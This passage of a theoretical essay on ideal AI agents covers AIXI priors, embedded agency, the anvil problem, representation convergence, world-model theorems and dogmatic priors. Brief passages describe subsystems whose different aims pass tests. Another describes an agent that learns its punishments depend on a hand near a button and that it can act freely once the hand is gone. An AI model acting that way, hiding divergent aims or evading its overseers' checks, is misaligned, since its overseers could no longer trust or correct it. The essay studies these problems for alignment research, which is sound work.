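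### Is equal weighting neutral?

Defenders of a single ideal reply that these ties have no bearing on our world, because equal weighting is a very implausible prior. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so they can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the sequences of *n* bits. An agent that weights all sequences equally is therefore almost certain from the start that its world is noise. It can never learn otherwise, because it gives the next bit even odds whatever it has seen, even a million 0s in a row.

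*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online post, accepts that Solomonoff's predictor is wrong as often as it is right on average over all bit-strings, but argues that the theorem has basically nothing to do with human-level AI. The loss bounds strengthen this reply. Solomonoff's mixture includes a forecaster that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The mixture therefore does almost as well as this forecaster if the world is noise, and beats it by an ever-growing margin if the world has a simple pattern.

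The relativist can agree that equal weighting is a terrible prior for anyone in our world. But calling it implausible relies on an expectation that the world has patterns, which is the kind of assumption Howson said every inductive inference needs. On this reading, the theorem shows that a learner has to favour some sequences, but not which ones.

Fairness doesn't settle the choice of prior, because the last two columns of the table are both fair. The fourth treats the eight sequences alike, so after 00 it gives another 0 a probability of 1/2. The fifth treats the four possible numbers of 1s alike, and gives 3/4. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* offers a partial remedy, which is to let the order of explanation decide between conflicting versions of the principle of indifference. If a process with some fixed chance of producing a 1 explains the sequence, one could spread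 belief evenly over the possible values of that chance, which gives the fifth column. This seems reasonable, but a relativist will say that the existence of such a process is a further claim about the world.

The loss bounds show that a broad prior is safer than a narrow one, but they don't determine which broad prior to use. The priors based on Hibbard's chess machine and the grue machine also give weight to every computable hypothesis, so they have the same kind of protection against unlimited loss.

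### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Howson and Sterkenburg argue that no prior can be justified absolutely. That is different from claiming that all priors are equally good. No-free-lunch theorems can't support the second claim, though people often cite them for it. The theorems show that all methods are equally good on average when the average uses equal weights, and if no prior has absolute authority, equal weighting doesn't either.

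One prior can also be better than another even if neither is justified in advance. In a world of long repetitions, a learner who expects repetition predicts better than one who expects alternation. A subjective Bayesian may still call both rational, just as two people can both reason validly from different premises. A broad prior is safer than a narrow one whatever the world is like.

The first claim alone challenges the idea of a single AIXI. The loss bounds limit the gap between two universal priors, but which of them does better depends on the world, and the rules of coherence don't settle that.

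## The case that an ideal agent must be part of its world

Other critics object to something more basic than AIXI's prior, the way its equation divides everything into an agent and an environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, makes the fullest case, using two invented characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and other things in it can study, copy or damage her.

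AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of Emmy. They argue that Emmy faces problems Alexei never does, so a close approximation of his solution may not help her. They describe four such problems and warn that the four overlap. They don't object to AIXI being impossible to run, because they agree with theoretical computer scientists that studying a procedure nobody would ever run can explain something about practical ones.

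### Four problems for an agent inside its world

The first is how to decide without a clean boundary between oneself and the world. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. AIXI's equation treats the action as an input and the outcome as an output, so AIXI takes the $10. Emmy's action is one of the facts about the world that she reasons about. If she is certain that she will take the $10, the probability that she takes the $5 is zero, and the usual formula for what would happen if she did requires dividing zero by zero.

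An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Now let P be the claim "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, because the agent would not have taken the $10, and an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that any sufficiently strong system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim. So a proof of P exists, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

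People don't make this mistake, and Demski and Garrabrant say nobody yet understands how we avoid it. One remedy is to have the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what each action leads to. But it may learn the wrong lesson. They imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. Stealing on a random impulse that the interviewer couldn't foresee might be profitable, but the interviewer wouldn't hire the sort of person who steals.

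Emmy also has to model a world that is larger than she is and that reacts to her models. A map of an unfinished road's final route can't be accurate if the builders read it and then build so as to prove it wrong. Even if the world didn't react to her models, Emmy couldn't store a complete description of it, because it includes her. AIXI starts with every hypothesis in full and learns by dropping those that fail, so Emmy can't learn the way AIXI does.

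Demski and Garrabrant accept that the loss bounds hold whether or not the truth is among the mixture's hypotheses, but those bounds cover only predictions. If the truth is missing, the agent's probabilities can swing back and forth forever and its estimates of hidden quantities can be badly wrong. The optimality results they cite for AIXI's actions all assume that the truth is among the hypotheses.

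Because Emmy is made of parts, she can improve herself or build something cleverer to act for her. Demski and Garrabrant compare the cleverer agent to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense in the adult's picture of the world, and the adult could make it seem to want almost anything by choosing the questions carefully. An agent that builds a much more intelligent successor is in the toddler's position, as is an agent whose future self will know far more than it does now. Each has to trust its successor without being able to predict it. In attempts to formalize this trust, agents that trust a successor because they trust their own reasoning end up inconsistent, while agents that trust it for no reason can put a task off forever, always leaving it to a later self.

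The fourth problem is keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. An agent that builds houses might give the staircase to a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs, and which has no reason to leave room for the bedrooms. Giving the subsystem the whole goal would only put a second house-builder inside the first. The risk is greater when the agent searches many candidates for a subsystem and keeps one that tests well, because a candidate with different aims can also pass the tests. Testing alone can't rule this out. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0, and the number of 1s an observer might need to see to be certain that a program never will grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

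### The anvil problem

AIXI is a mathematical function, so nothing can physically damage it. The best-known objections to it concern physical machines that would follow its equation approximately. AIXItl, Hutter's version with limits on running time and program length, could exist in a large enough universe. The main question is whether such a machine's mistakes would fade as it came closer to AIXI. If they come from the equation, they count against the ideal.

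Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, develops a criticism by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and argues that AIXI's problems come from its equation. He calls AIXI Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. Suppose someone builds a machine of this kind and rewards it for scientific discoveries, and one day it drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. It may predict that the anvil will smash the hardware. But every program it considers receives the agent's actions from outside, and the equation assumes that the agent will go on choosing the best action, so the machine has no hypothesis in which its hardware chooses its actions.

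Much of the post is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests punishing the machine a little whenever it nears a cliff or lifts an anvil. Bensinger replies that the machine would learn only what its programmers think is dangerous, and would notice that the punishments depend on a hand near a button. Once the hand is gone, he argues, a good Bayesian will test whether the cliff is really dangerous. Xia also suggests a special "death" symbol, or programs that halt. Bensinger answers that a program that reproduces everything so far and then halts is longer than one that reproduces it and continues. Solomonoff's predictor can foresee an ending when the data lead up to it, as in 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, but an agent's experience before a fatal accident rarely contains such a pattern.

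Bensinger also published replies from three anonymous AIXI specialists. One saw no real difference between death and endless black screens with the worst possible reward, a computable pattern that already has some weight in AIXI's prior. This specialist added that any learner, including a human, may not know that an anvil is deadly before trying it. Another thought that AIXI initially assigns a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ to dying at time *t*, where *K* is the complexity of *t*, and that suitable experience could push this probability arbitrarily close to one. He wanted a formal proof or disproof. He also doubted that the problem would affect systems up to human level, since children begin with a self-centred view of the world and learn a more objective one because it is more useful.

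The specialists are right that AIXI's definition allows for death in some sense. In its current form, some programs stop producing percepts, and the agent counts the missing rewards as zero. As a result, an agent that knows its environment will try to avoid death if rewards range from 0 to 1, but will seek it if they range from −1 to 0, because zero is then the best it can get.

Experience helps less than the specialist hoped. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk is. It can still assign a high risk to actions it doesn't take, so it may learn that it will go on living without concluding that it is indestructible. Whether it leaves the anvil alone depends on its prior and on what it has learned about anvils. Bensinger accepts that a well-trained agent of this kind might avoid destroying itself, but he objects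 that, however much it learned, it would never understand that its reasoning depends on hardware that can be destroyed.

### Learning from others like itself

Bensinger argues that AIXI can't properly learn about death by watching others, as humans mostly do, because it has no hypothesis in which another agent is the same kind of thing as itself. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can describe an agent like AIXI. AIXItl is computable, but if it considers programs of up to 1,000 bits, it needs more than 10³⁰⁰ steps per cycle, far beyond the limit it sets for its hypotheses. Two identical AIXItls could therefore meet and never fully model each other.

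One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* thought that two such agents might still recognize each other if they first studied themselves with cameras and mirrors. Another answered that this wouldn't teach them about death, because destroying one machine doesn't end the other's percepts but only gives it one more input. The first commenter then proposed a stronger version, in which several AIXItls can also read one another's percepts and someone drops an anvil on one of them. The survivors would see the crushed machine's percepts turn to garbage and might infer that anvils do the same to anything built that way. The specialists added that people don't fully understand themselves either, and that AIXI would build ever better approximate models of its own body.

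That seems a fair reply if the question is whether a machine can avoid accidents. It does not answer the objection to the definition, because an ideal agent that can only approximate itself may misjudge worlds that contain it. Bensinger instead proposes a prior over simple universes, combined with "bridge hypotheses", adjustable guesses about how physical events in a universe correspond to the agent's experiences. He admits that he has no mathematics for this and that it might have worse flaws.

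### An agent whose code others can read

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different problem for a physical AIXI. Suppose it negotiates with someone who can read its code and will make a deal only if the code contains a certain commitment. AIXI models the other party as responding to its actions. It can't represent a response to the computation that produces them, so it can't choose to run some program internally as a visible promise. If AIXItl's actions could rewrite its own source code, it would no longer be AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl wouldn't apply to it.

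Wyeth replies that AIXI, being uncomputable, has no code to read, so the objection applies only to approximations and depends on how engineers build them. He doubts that such situations are common in practice. A patient whose doctor will treat him only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern could do little beyond choosing what to think about. Wyeth would similarly let an approximation choose what to compute next, as one of its actions. For most other cases he recommends keeping the code secret. Adding that choice may be sound engineering, but it gives up the clean separation between agent and environment that AIXI's equation assumes, because some of the agent's actions now take place inside the agent.

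### Would AIXI think its actions have no effect?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that a physical approximation of AIXI would fail in a stranger way than by dropping an anvil on itself. He imagines it running on a computer in an indestructible box. As it learns physics, it finds two explanations for the box's output. In one, the agent's chosen actions enter the world from outside and determine the output. In the other, the computer calculates the output by ordinary physical law, and the chosen actions have no effect. Christiano thinks the second is simpler, because the first needs an outside agent whose choices happen to match what the computer would do anyway. The agent would then come to doubt that its decisions matter, consider only far-fetched possibilities in which they do, and behave erratically. As a commenter on the post put it, nobody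 programmed the machine to model itself, so it can't recognise itself in the simpler explanation.

Wyeth answers that Christiano has overlooked how Hutter set up the hypotheses. Every program receives the agent's actions as a free input. A program can therefore read the box's output from that input, while the physical explanation has to include a computation of what the computer will choose. Wyeth concludes that the explanation in which the agent's choices are real is always simpler, provided that the actions the agent sees performed match its own record.

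"Always" may be too strong. A program that uses the free input still has to specify where in the physical world the actions enter, which takes some extra bits. The rival doesn't need those bits, but it loses weight each time it mispredicts a choice. No program computes AIXI's whole policy, and an approximation of AIXI usually lacks the compute to simulate itself, so the rival should lose out when the agent faces varied choices. If the right action is always obvious, the rival could keep its weight.

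Wyeth's second answer is that hypotheses in which actions have no effect cancel out when the agent compares actions. If they have a combined probability of 99% and predict a reward of 0.5, they add 0.495 to the value of every action, so the choice depends only on the remaining 1%. Christiano could accept this arithmetic, since his worry is about the hypotheses in that 1%.

### Teaching an AIXI to protect itself

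Wyeth concedes that an approximation of ordinary AIXI might well destroy itself, and he has proposed a change to how AIXI responds to actions it would not have chosen, which he thinks would prevent this. For example, the agent with the two buttons decides to press right, but an engineer holds a magnet to its circuits and its arm presses left. Ordinary AIXI then behaves like someone who has just taken over the controller from a foolish friend. It treats the left press as a bad player's move and learns nothing from it about the rules of the game.

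Wyeth's version ignores its record of past actions and instead recalculates what it would have chosen at each step, given its percepts, and treats that as what it did. If it can also see its arm, it has evidence that it chose to move right but its arm moved left, and the simplest explanation is that magnets near its circuits change its actions. Wyeth proved that, in a world that corrupts its actions by any computable rule, this agent does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would if the rule were an explicit part of the environment. After its engineers have tampered with it harmlessly, the agent should infer that an anvil would corrupt its actions permanently, perhaps leaving it with no further reward.

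Xia also suggested harmless tampering, but Bensinger objected that this teaches a machine to fear its programmers' disapproval. Wyeth's agent needs no punishment button, because it learns about its own loss of control. It still needs careful engineers at the start and a clear view of what it is doing.

The repair leaves AIXI's hypotheses unchanged. The agent still can't believe that its hardware produces its choices. It only learns when the hardware will fail to carry them out. It would act sensibly near anvils while holding false beliefs about itself, which is enough for Wyeth's purposes but not for Demski and Garrabrant's. Wyeth suspects that the demand for a fully embedded ideal may be too vague to have a unique answer, and that a small modification of AIXI could solve most of the problems in practice. His example is human beings, who managed for thousands of years while believing that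 their minds were separate from their bodies. Bensinger answered a similar argument by saying that human beings, whatever they believe, can see others die and draw conclusions about themselves.

Upgrades are harder for a machine to learn about than damage. It can learn by experiment what happens when a component fails, but not what it would decide with ten times its present computing power. Wyeth suggests that as an approximation of AIXI gained computing power, it might come to treat its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and so learn that more computing power is worth having, but he has not been able to prove this.

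## The case that the world and the training process pick the limit

Engineers building an AI system choose a neural network, a body of data and a training method, not a universal Turing machine. Some researchers think that different choices will still lead to similar systems. If so, real systems could converge because they learn about the same world under similar pressures, even if the formal ideal leaves the prior open. The case for this view combines a hypothesis about neural networks with theorems about concepts and competence, though none of this work was aimed at finding an ideal agent.

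### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. Two networks' lists may differ in length, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. If an image model puts photographs of robins near those of sparrows and far from those of trucks, and a language model does the same with captions, their representations are aligned.

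Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks grow and train on more data and more tasks, their representations converge on a "shared statistical model of reality", even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them should recover the structure behind them. Huh and colleagues found that more capable networks had more closely aligned representations, and they offer three reasons to expect convergence.

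The first reason they give is that every task rules out some representations. To tell cats from trucks, a network could look for fur, wheels or a sofa in the background. If it also has to name the breed, count the legs and describe the room, few of these shortcuts will work. Predicting the next word of text from across the internet involves a vast number of tasks, so it should leave few workable representations.

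Larger networks should also find the same solution, assuming that there is a single best one, because they are more likely to be able to express it. A small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks of different designs will end up with different compromises.

But a network with a billion weights (adjustable numbers) can also fit the same data in far more ways than one with a million, and many of those ways are needlessly complicated. The third reason addresses this problem. Training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think it does so more strongly in larger networks.

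These reasons make convergence plausible but do not guarantee it. A small set of solutions can still contain two that have little in common. For instance, no task set before 2050 will separate the green hypothesis from the grue one. Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it. A network's design and training method act somewhat like a reference machine, so networks that share them may agree because they share a bias. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the convergence may come from the habits of the field, since researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans and favour designs that run well on the computers they have.

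### Proofs in simplified settings

Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealized world made of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. A learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best learner of this type gives two observations *a* and *b* the similarity

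$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant, where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. If each of two events makes up 10% of all observations, chance alone would pair them 1% of the time. If they actually make up 4% of the pairs, their similarity is the logarithm of 4. Pictures and descriptions both match the events one to one, so these probabilities are the same for either. A learner that sees only pictures therefore arrives at the same similarities as one that reads only descriptions.

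Real pictures and descriptions don't contain exactly the same information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys what it is like to watch a total eclipse. Huh and colleagues suggest that two representations will therefore agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. They also don't expect narrow systems to converge, such as one that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane.

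Another proof gives the training method a larger role. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) covers deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose layers can only multiply and add. They are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small random sample of data. As Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, two such networks with different widths and depths, trained on different data, end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, apart from a rotation. Most of the solutions with the best possible score lack this property, so a good score alone wouldn't produce the match; the training method selects the solutions that have it. Ziyin and Chuang add that the proof suggests at least six ways the agreement could break down. If the result carries over to realistic networks, it would explain why they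 converge, but the limit would then depend on the training method, and another method might lead to a different limit.

Some critics think the hypothesis claims too much about reality. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the reported alignment is spurious correlation. It also suggests, more modestly, that different networks may converge on a shared model of whatever structure generates their data, which would be enough to give them a common limit.

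### Concepts that two agents must share

Two agents could make the same predictions and still think in different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that scientific theories can likewise agree on everything testable while differing completely in their internal structure. Yet babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of likely meanings. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee that agents who make the same predictions also share concepts.

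A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose Alice and Bob both watch someone flip a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. They give the same probability to every possible result, but they may explain the results with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent to account for everything that connects the two batches. This condition is called mediation. Once you know the value of the latent Λ, one batch tells you nothing more about the other:

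$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Alice's latent is the coin's bias, which meets the condition because the flips are independent once the bias is known. It also nearly meets a further condition, redundancy, which requires that Λ can be worked out from either batch alone, because a thousand flips give a good estimate of the bias. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses. Bob may think about the coin's shape and where its weight lies, but those facts determine its bias.

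Bob's latent must contain everything the two batches have in common. Alice's latent can be worked out from either batch alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it.

Natural latents are also the only ones with this guarantee. Bob can use either batch as his latent, since each trivially accounts for its own connection with the other. So for Alice's variable to follow from any latent Bob might use, it must follow from each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

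If each batch is a single flip, the bias still accounts for the connection between the flips, but one flip gives little information about it. If Bob uses the first flip as his latent, nobody can recover Alice's bias from it. A shared concept is therefore guaranteed only if the world repeats the same information in many places, as a gas does when every part of it has the same temperature.

The theorems allow for approximation, but they assume that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. An agent who expects green emeralds and one who expects grue emeralds disagree about 2050, so the theorems don't cover a latent that includes those later emeralds. For many pairs of observations, no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many kinds of systems to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent contains the least information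 that can account for the connection between the observations, which should suit any system with limited room for information. They offer this as an intuition that their theorems don't cover.

### Why competence requires a model

Other theorems start with assumptions about what an agent can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 50%, the agent has to succeed at least 45% of the time.

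The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always sees the current state. The probabilities of the next state must depend only on the current state and the action, and must not change over time. The agent must not choose its actions at random.

Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

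$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.0068 at depth 10,001. Richens and colleagues call the full set of these probabilities a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

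For example, suppose a door opens three times in ten when the agent pushes it. An observer lets the agent choose whether to aim for the door to open at most *r* times in the next ten pushes or more than *r* times. Each goal starts with a different action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. If *r* is 2, the best choice is "more than 2", which has a 62% chance. If *r* is 3, it is "at most 3", with a 65% chance. From this switch, the observer can conclude that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time, and more pushes would narrow the range. The agent's choices contain the same information as a list of probabilities, even if it has no such list internally.

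By contrast, agents that care only about the next step need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the agents' choices.

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible across a large enough set of known changes to the world must have learned an approximate causal model. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible performance, the errors in its model grow in proportion to the shortfall. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms to keep making good decisions without trial and error. The theorem covers almost all problems in which the agent's decision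 doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine its success, as in diagnosis.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that an agent must have a world model even if it only performs well on average. Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals in the proof still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. This limits how far the theorem applies in practice, because trainers can only reward what somebody or something observes.

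### What a shared model leaves open

The theorems show that competence requires a model, but not that training will produce competence. Richens and colleagues also say that their proof doesn't reveal how an agent uses its model, or whether it plans with it. Even if training produces highly competent agents, all with accurate models of the same world, they could still differ in their goals, in their expectations about actions they have never tried and in how they turn beliefs into choices.

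Agents with different goals can need much the same model of the world, just as a locksmith and a burglar both need to know how a lock works. In the 2025 theorem the goal is an input, and the agent has to do well at every goal on a long list, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one of them. Richens and Everitt prove that one causal model is enough to find the best policy for any measure of success defined on the environment. Developers may still give different systems similar goals by rewarding similar behaviour, but that agreement would come from the rewards, not from learning about the world.

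A shared model also doesn't settle what agents expect from actions they haven't tried. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. At depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem allows an error of 0.0015, which is 15 times that probability. One competent agent could therefore treat the accident as impossible while another thinks it ten times as likely as it is. The theorem doesn't cover irreversible accidents, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a machine that has dropped an anvil on itself can't return to its earlier state.

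Passive observation doesn't fill this gap. Hospital records may show that patients who take a drug die more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may give it to the sickest patients. If the records contain nothing else, both explanations fit them equally well, and an agent that has never run a trial has to rely on its prior to choose between them. Richens and Everitt cite a theorem that observation alone almost never settles every question about what an intervention would do. The Platonic hypothesis offers little help, because researchers have tested it mostly on pictures and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), its extension to the results of actions remains "largely unexplored".

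Agents with the same model and the same goal can also choose differently. Offered a sure reward of 0.4 or an even chance of getting 1 or nothing, an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the gamble, while a cautious agent takes the 0.4. The 2025 theorem can't distinguish these agents because it covers only goals that are either achieved or not, and for such goals both kinds of agent pick the action most likely to succeed.

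The theorem also covers only environments that respond to nothing but the current state and the agent's action. That leaves out anyone who responds to what the agent is disposed to do, like the interviewer who won't hire a security guard who would steal. Two applicants could share a perfectly accurate model of that interviewer and still disagree about whether it makes sense to steal once hired.

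## Does a bad prior wear off once the agent acts?

Two agents with equally accurate models of what they have seen can still disagree about what they haven't tried. For a pure predictor, the invariance theorem limits how much an unlucky choice of reference machine can worsen its predictions. An agent would need a similar limit on lost reward, but Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has none. They construct universal machines that make AIXI behave very badly, in some cases for as long as it lives.

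### A machine that makes every action look the same

Their simpler construction concerns an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of *m* cycles. Take an ordinary universal machine *U* and build another, *U*′, which treats the first *m* bits of every program as a list of swaps. A 1 in position *k* of the list exchanges the agent's two actions in cycle *k*, and a 0 leaves them alone. *U*′ then runs the rest of the program on *U* with the altered actions:

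$$U'(s\,p,\; a_1..a_m) = U(p,\; a_1..a_m \text{ xor } s)$$

Here *s* is the list of swaps, *p* is the rest of the program and xor exchanges 0 and 1 wherever *s* has a 1. The universal prior comes from feeding the machine fair coin tosses, so every list is equally likely. It is as if somebody tossed a coin before each press to decide whether to cross the wires of the two buttons. Pressing left and pressing right then have the same expected result in every cycle, and the agent learns nothing about the next toss from earlier cycles. All policies therefore have the same expected reward under this mixture, so they all count as AIXI. Leike and Hutter call the mixture the indifference prior.

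Predictors have similar trouble with short sequences. *U*′ has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, so each hypothesis has more bits than the agent's life has cycles. The swaps also stop after cycle *m*, so the result no longer holds if the agent's life is extended without changing the machine.

### The dogmatic prior

The other construction doesn't depend on a short life. Choose any policy π that a computer can carry out, however foolish. Then imagine an environment ν that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of zero in that cycle and in every later one. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. They now define a new mixture that gives ν a very large weight:

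$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

ε is a small positive number. The new mixture still contains everything in ξ, so it still gives some weight to every computable environment, and some universal machine produces it. They call its prior dogmatic, because fear of hell keeps the agent loyal to π.

The proof that AIXI follows π has three steps. First, ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so the odds of ν to ξ stay at ½ to ε/2 and the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).

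Values here lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means the highest possible reward in every cycle. ν and ξ predict the same rewards for an agent that follows π, so the agent assigns π the same value as an agent with the ordinary mixture would.

Finally, consider a departure from π. With probability 1/(1 + ε) it brings nothing at all, and otherwise it brings at most 1, so its value is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

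As long as the ordinary mixture values π at more than ε, following π is therefore the agent's only optimal choice.

Suppose ε is 0.01, the agent faces two slot-machine arms, and π is "always pull the left arm". The left arm gives a reward of 0.02 on every pull, and the right arm would give 1. The agent is 99% sure that pulling the right arm even once would bring zero reward forever, so it values that pull at less than 0.01. Its estimate for the left arm settles at 0.02, because AIXI learns the value of its own policy. Unless that estimate drops below 0.01 on the way, the agent will pull the left arm forever and collect a fiftieth of the reward it could have had. If the left arm gave only 0.005, the estimate would eventually fall below 0.01, and the agent might try the right arm. So ε sets how low the agent's estimate of the value of following π must fall before it might do something else.

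### Why predictors recover and agents don't

The dogmatic prior does almost no harm to prediction, which makes it an excellent prior by the standards of the invariance theorem. The new mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least ε/2 times the probability ξ gives it. For ε = 0.01, its extra log loss is therefore at most about 7.6 bits over an unlimited future. On the path the agent follows, ν and ξ agree, so the extra loss is less than 1 bit.

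An observer who saw the reward each arm would have given in each cycle would drop the dogma at once, but the agent sees only the result of its own pull. AIXI's on-policy guarantees all still hold, because the agent has correctly learned that its own policy earns 0.02.

A bad prior can hurt AIXI even in a prediction task if its predictions are actions. Leike and Hutter consider a game that pays 1 for each correctly guessed bit and 0 for a wrong one, and a policy that gets every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. AIXI may well be able to work out the next bit, but it still follows the policy because its prior makes it expect a worse result if it departs from it.

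However, AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it looks only one cycle ahead. When the policy will get a bit wrong, the agent expects no reward in that cycle from following it, so it has nothing to lose by guessing differently. After a correct guess that pays 1, it knows that the threat was false.

In some larger classes of environments, the prior also wears off on its own. Hutter proved this for environments with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and where the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, so that it cares about an ever longer stretch of the future, the policy with the highest expected reward under a mixture of such environments eventually does as well as possible. A dogmatic prior relies on the threat of permanent punishment, which is impossible in these environments because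 the agent can always recover.

### Are such machines contrived?

Leike and Hutter themselves regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. One natural way to exclude unnatural machines is to demand short interpreters between them and some ordinary machine. The paper lists upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters, in both directions:

| | Ordinary programs on the bad machine | The bad machine's programs on the ordinary machine |
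|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime *m* | *m* bits | *K*(*U*) + *K*(*m*) + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior, policy π | −log₂ ε bits, rounded up | *K*(*U*) + *K*(π) + *K*(ε) + a constant |

For a lifetime of a million cycles, the indifference prior needs a million bits in the first direction, so requiring short interpreters rules it out. The dogmatic prior needs only 7 bits when ε = 0.01, and 20 bits when ε is one in a million.

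The length of the interpreter in the other direction depends mainly on the policy it has to describe. "Always pull the left arm" and "do nothing" each take very few bits, so a limit on interpreter length excludes complicated dogmas much better than simple ones. Such a limit also requires somebody to choose the ordinary machine first.

The defence that such machines are contrived has some force, since nobody would knowingly give an agent a belief that the right arm leads to hell. But the defence needs a criterion for dogma itself. The theorems about AIXI hold for every universal machine, so a designer can't use them to identify which machines contain such a belief.

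### What happens to the intelligence scores

Hibbard had already shown that, with a suitable machine, a game of chess can account for almost all of an agent's measured intelligence. The dogmatic prior leads to stronger results, which are relevant to the continuum of intelligence on which Genewein and colleagues compare humans, AI systems and AIXI.

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1 on the Legg–Hutter measure, because the measure includes one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. AIXI gets the highest score when it uses the same universal machine as the measure, and a policy that minimizes expected reward under the same mixture gets the lowest. A computable policy can get arbitrarily close to either score by looking up the right actions for the first *k* cycles in a table and taking any actions afterwards. With γ = 0.95, rewards after the first 90 cycles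 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a table that covers those cycles gets within 0.01 of the intended score.

We can build a dogmatic prior around the table that scores close to the minimum on the original machine's measure. AIXI with this prior follows the table, so it also scores close to the minimum. AIXI with the original machine's prior satisfies the same equation but gets the highest score on that measure.

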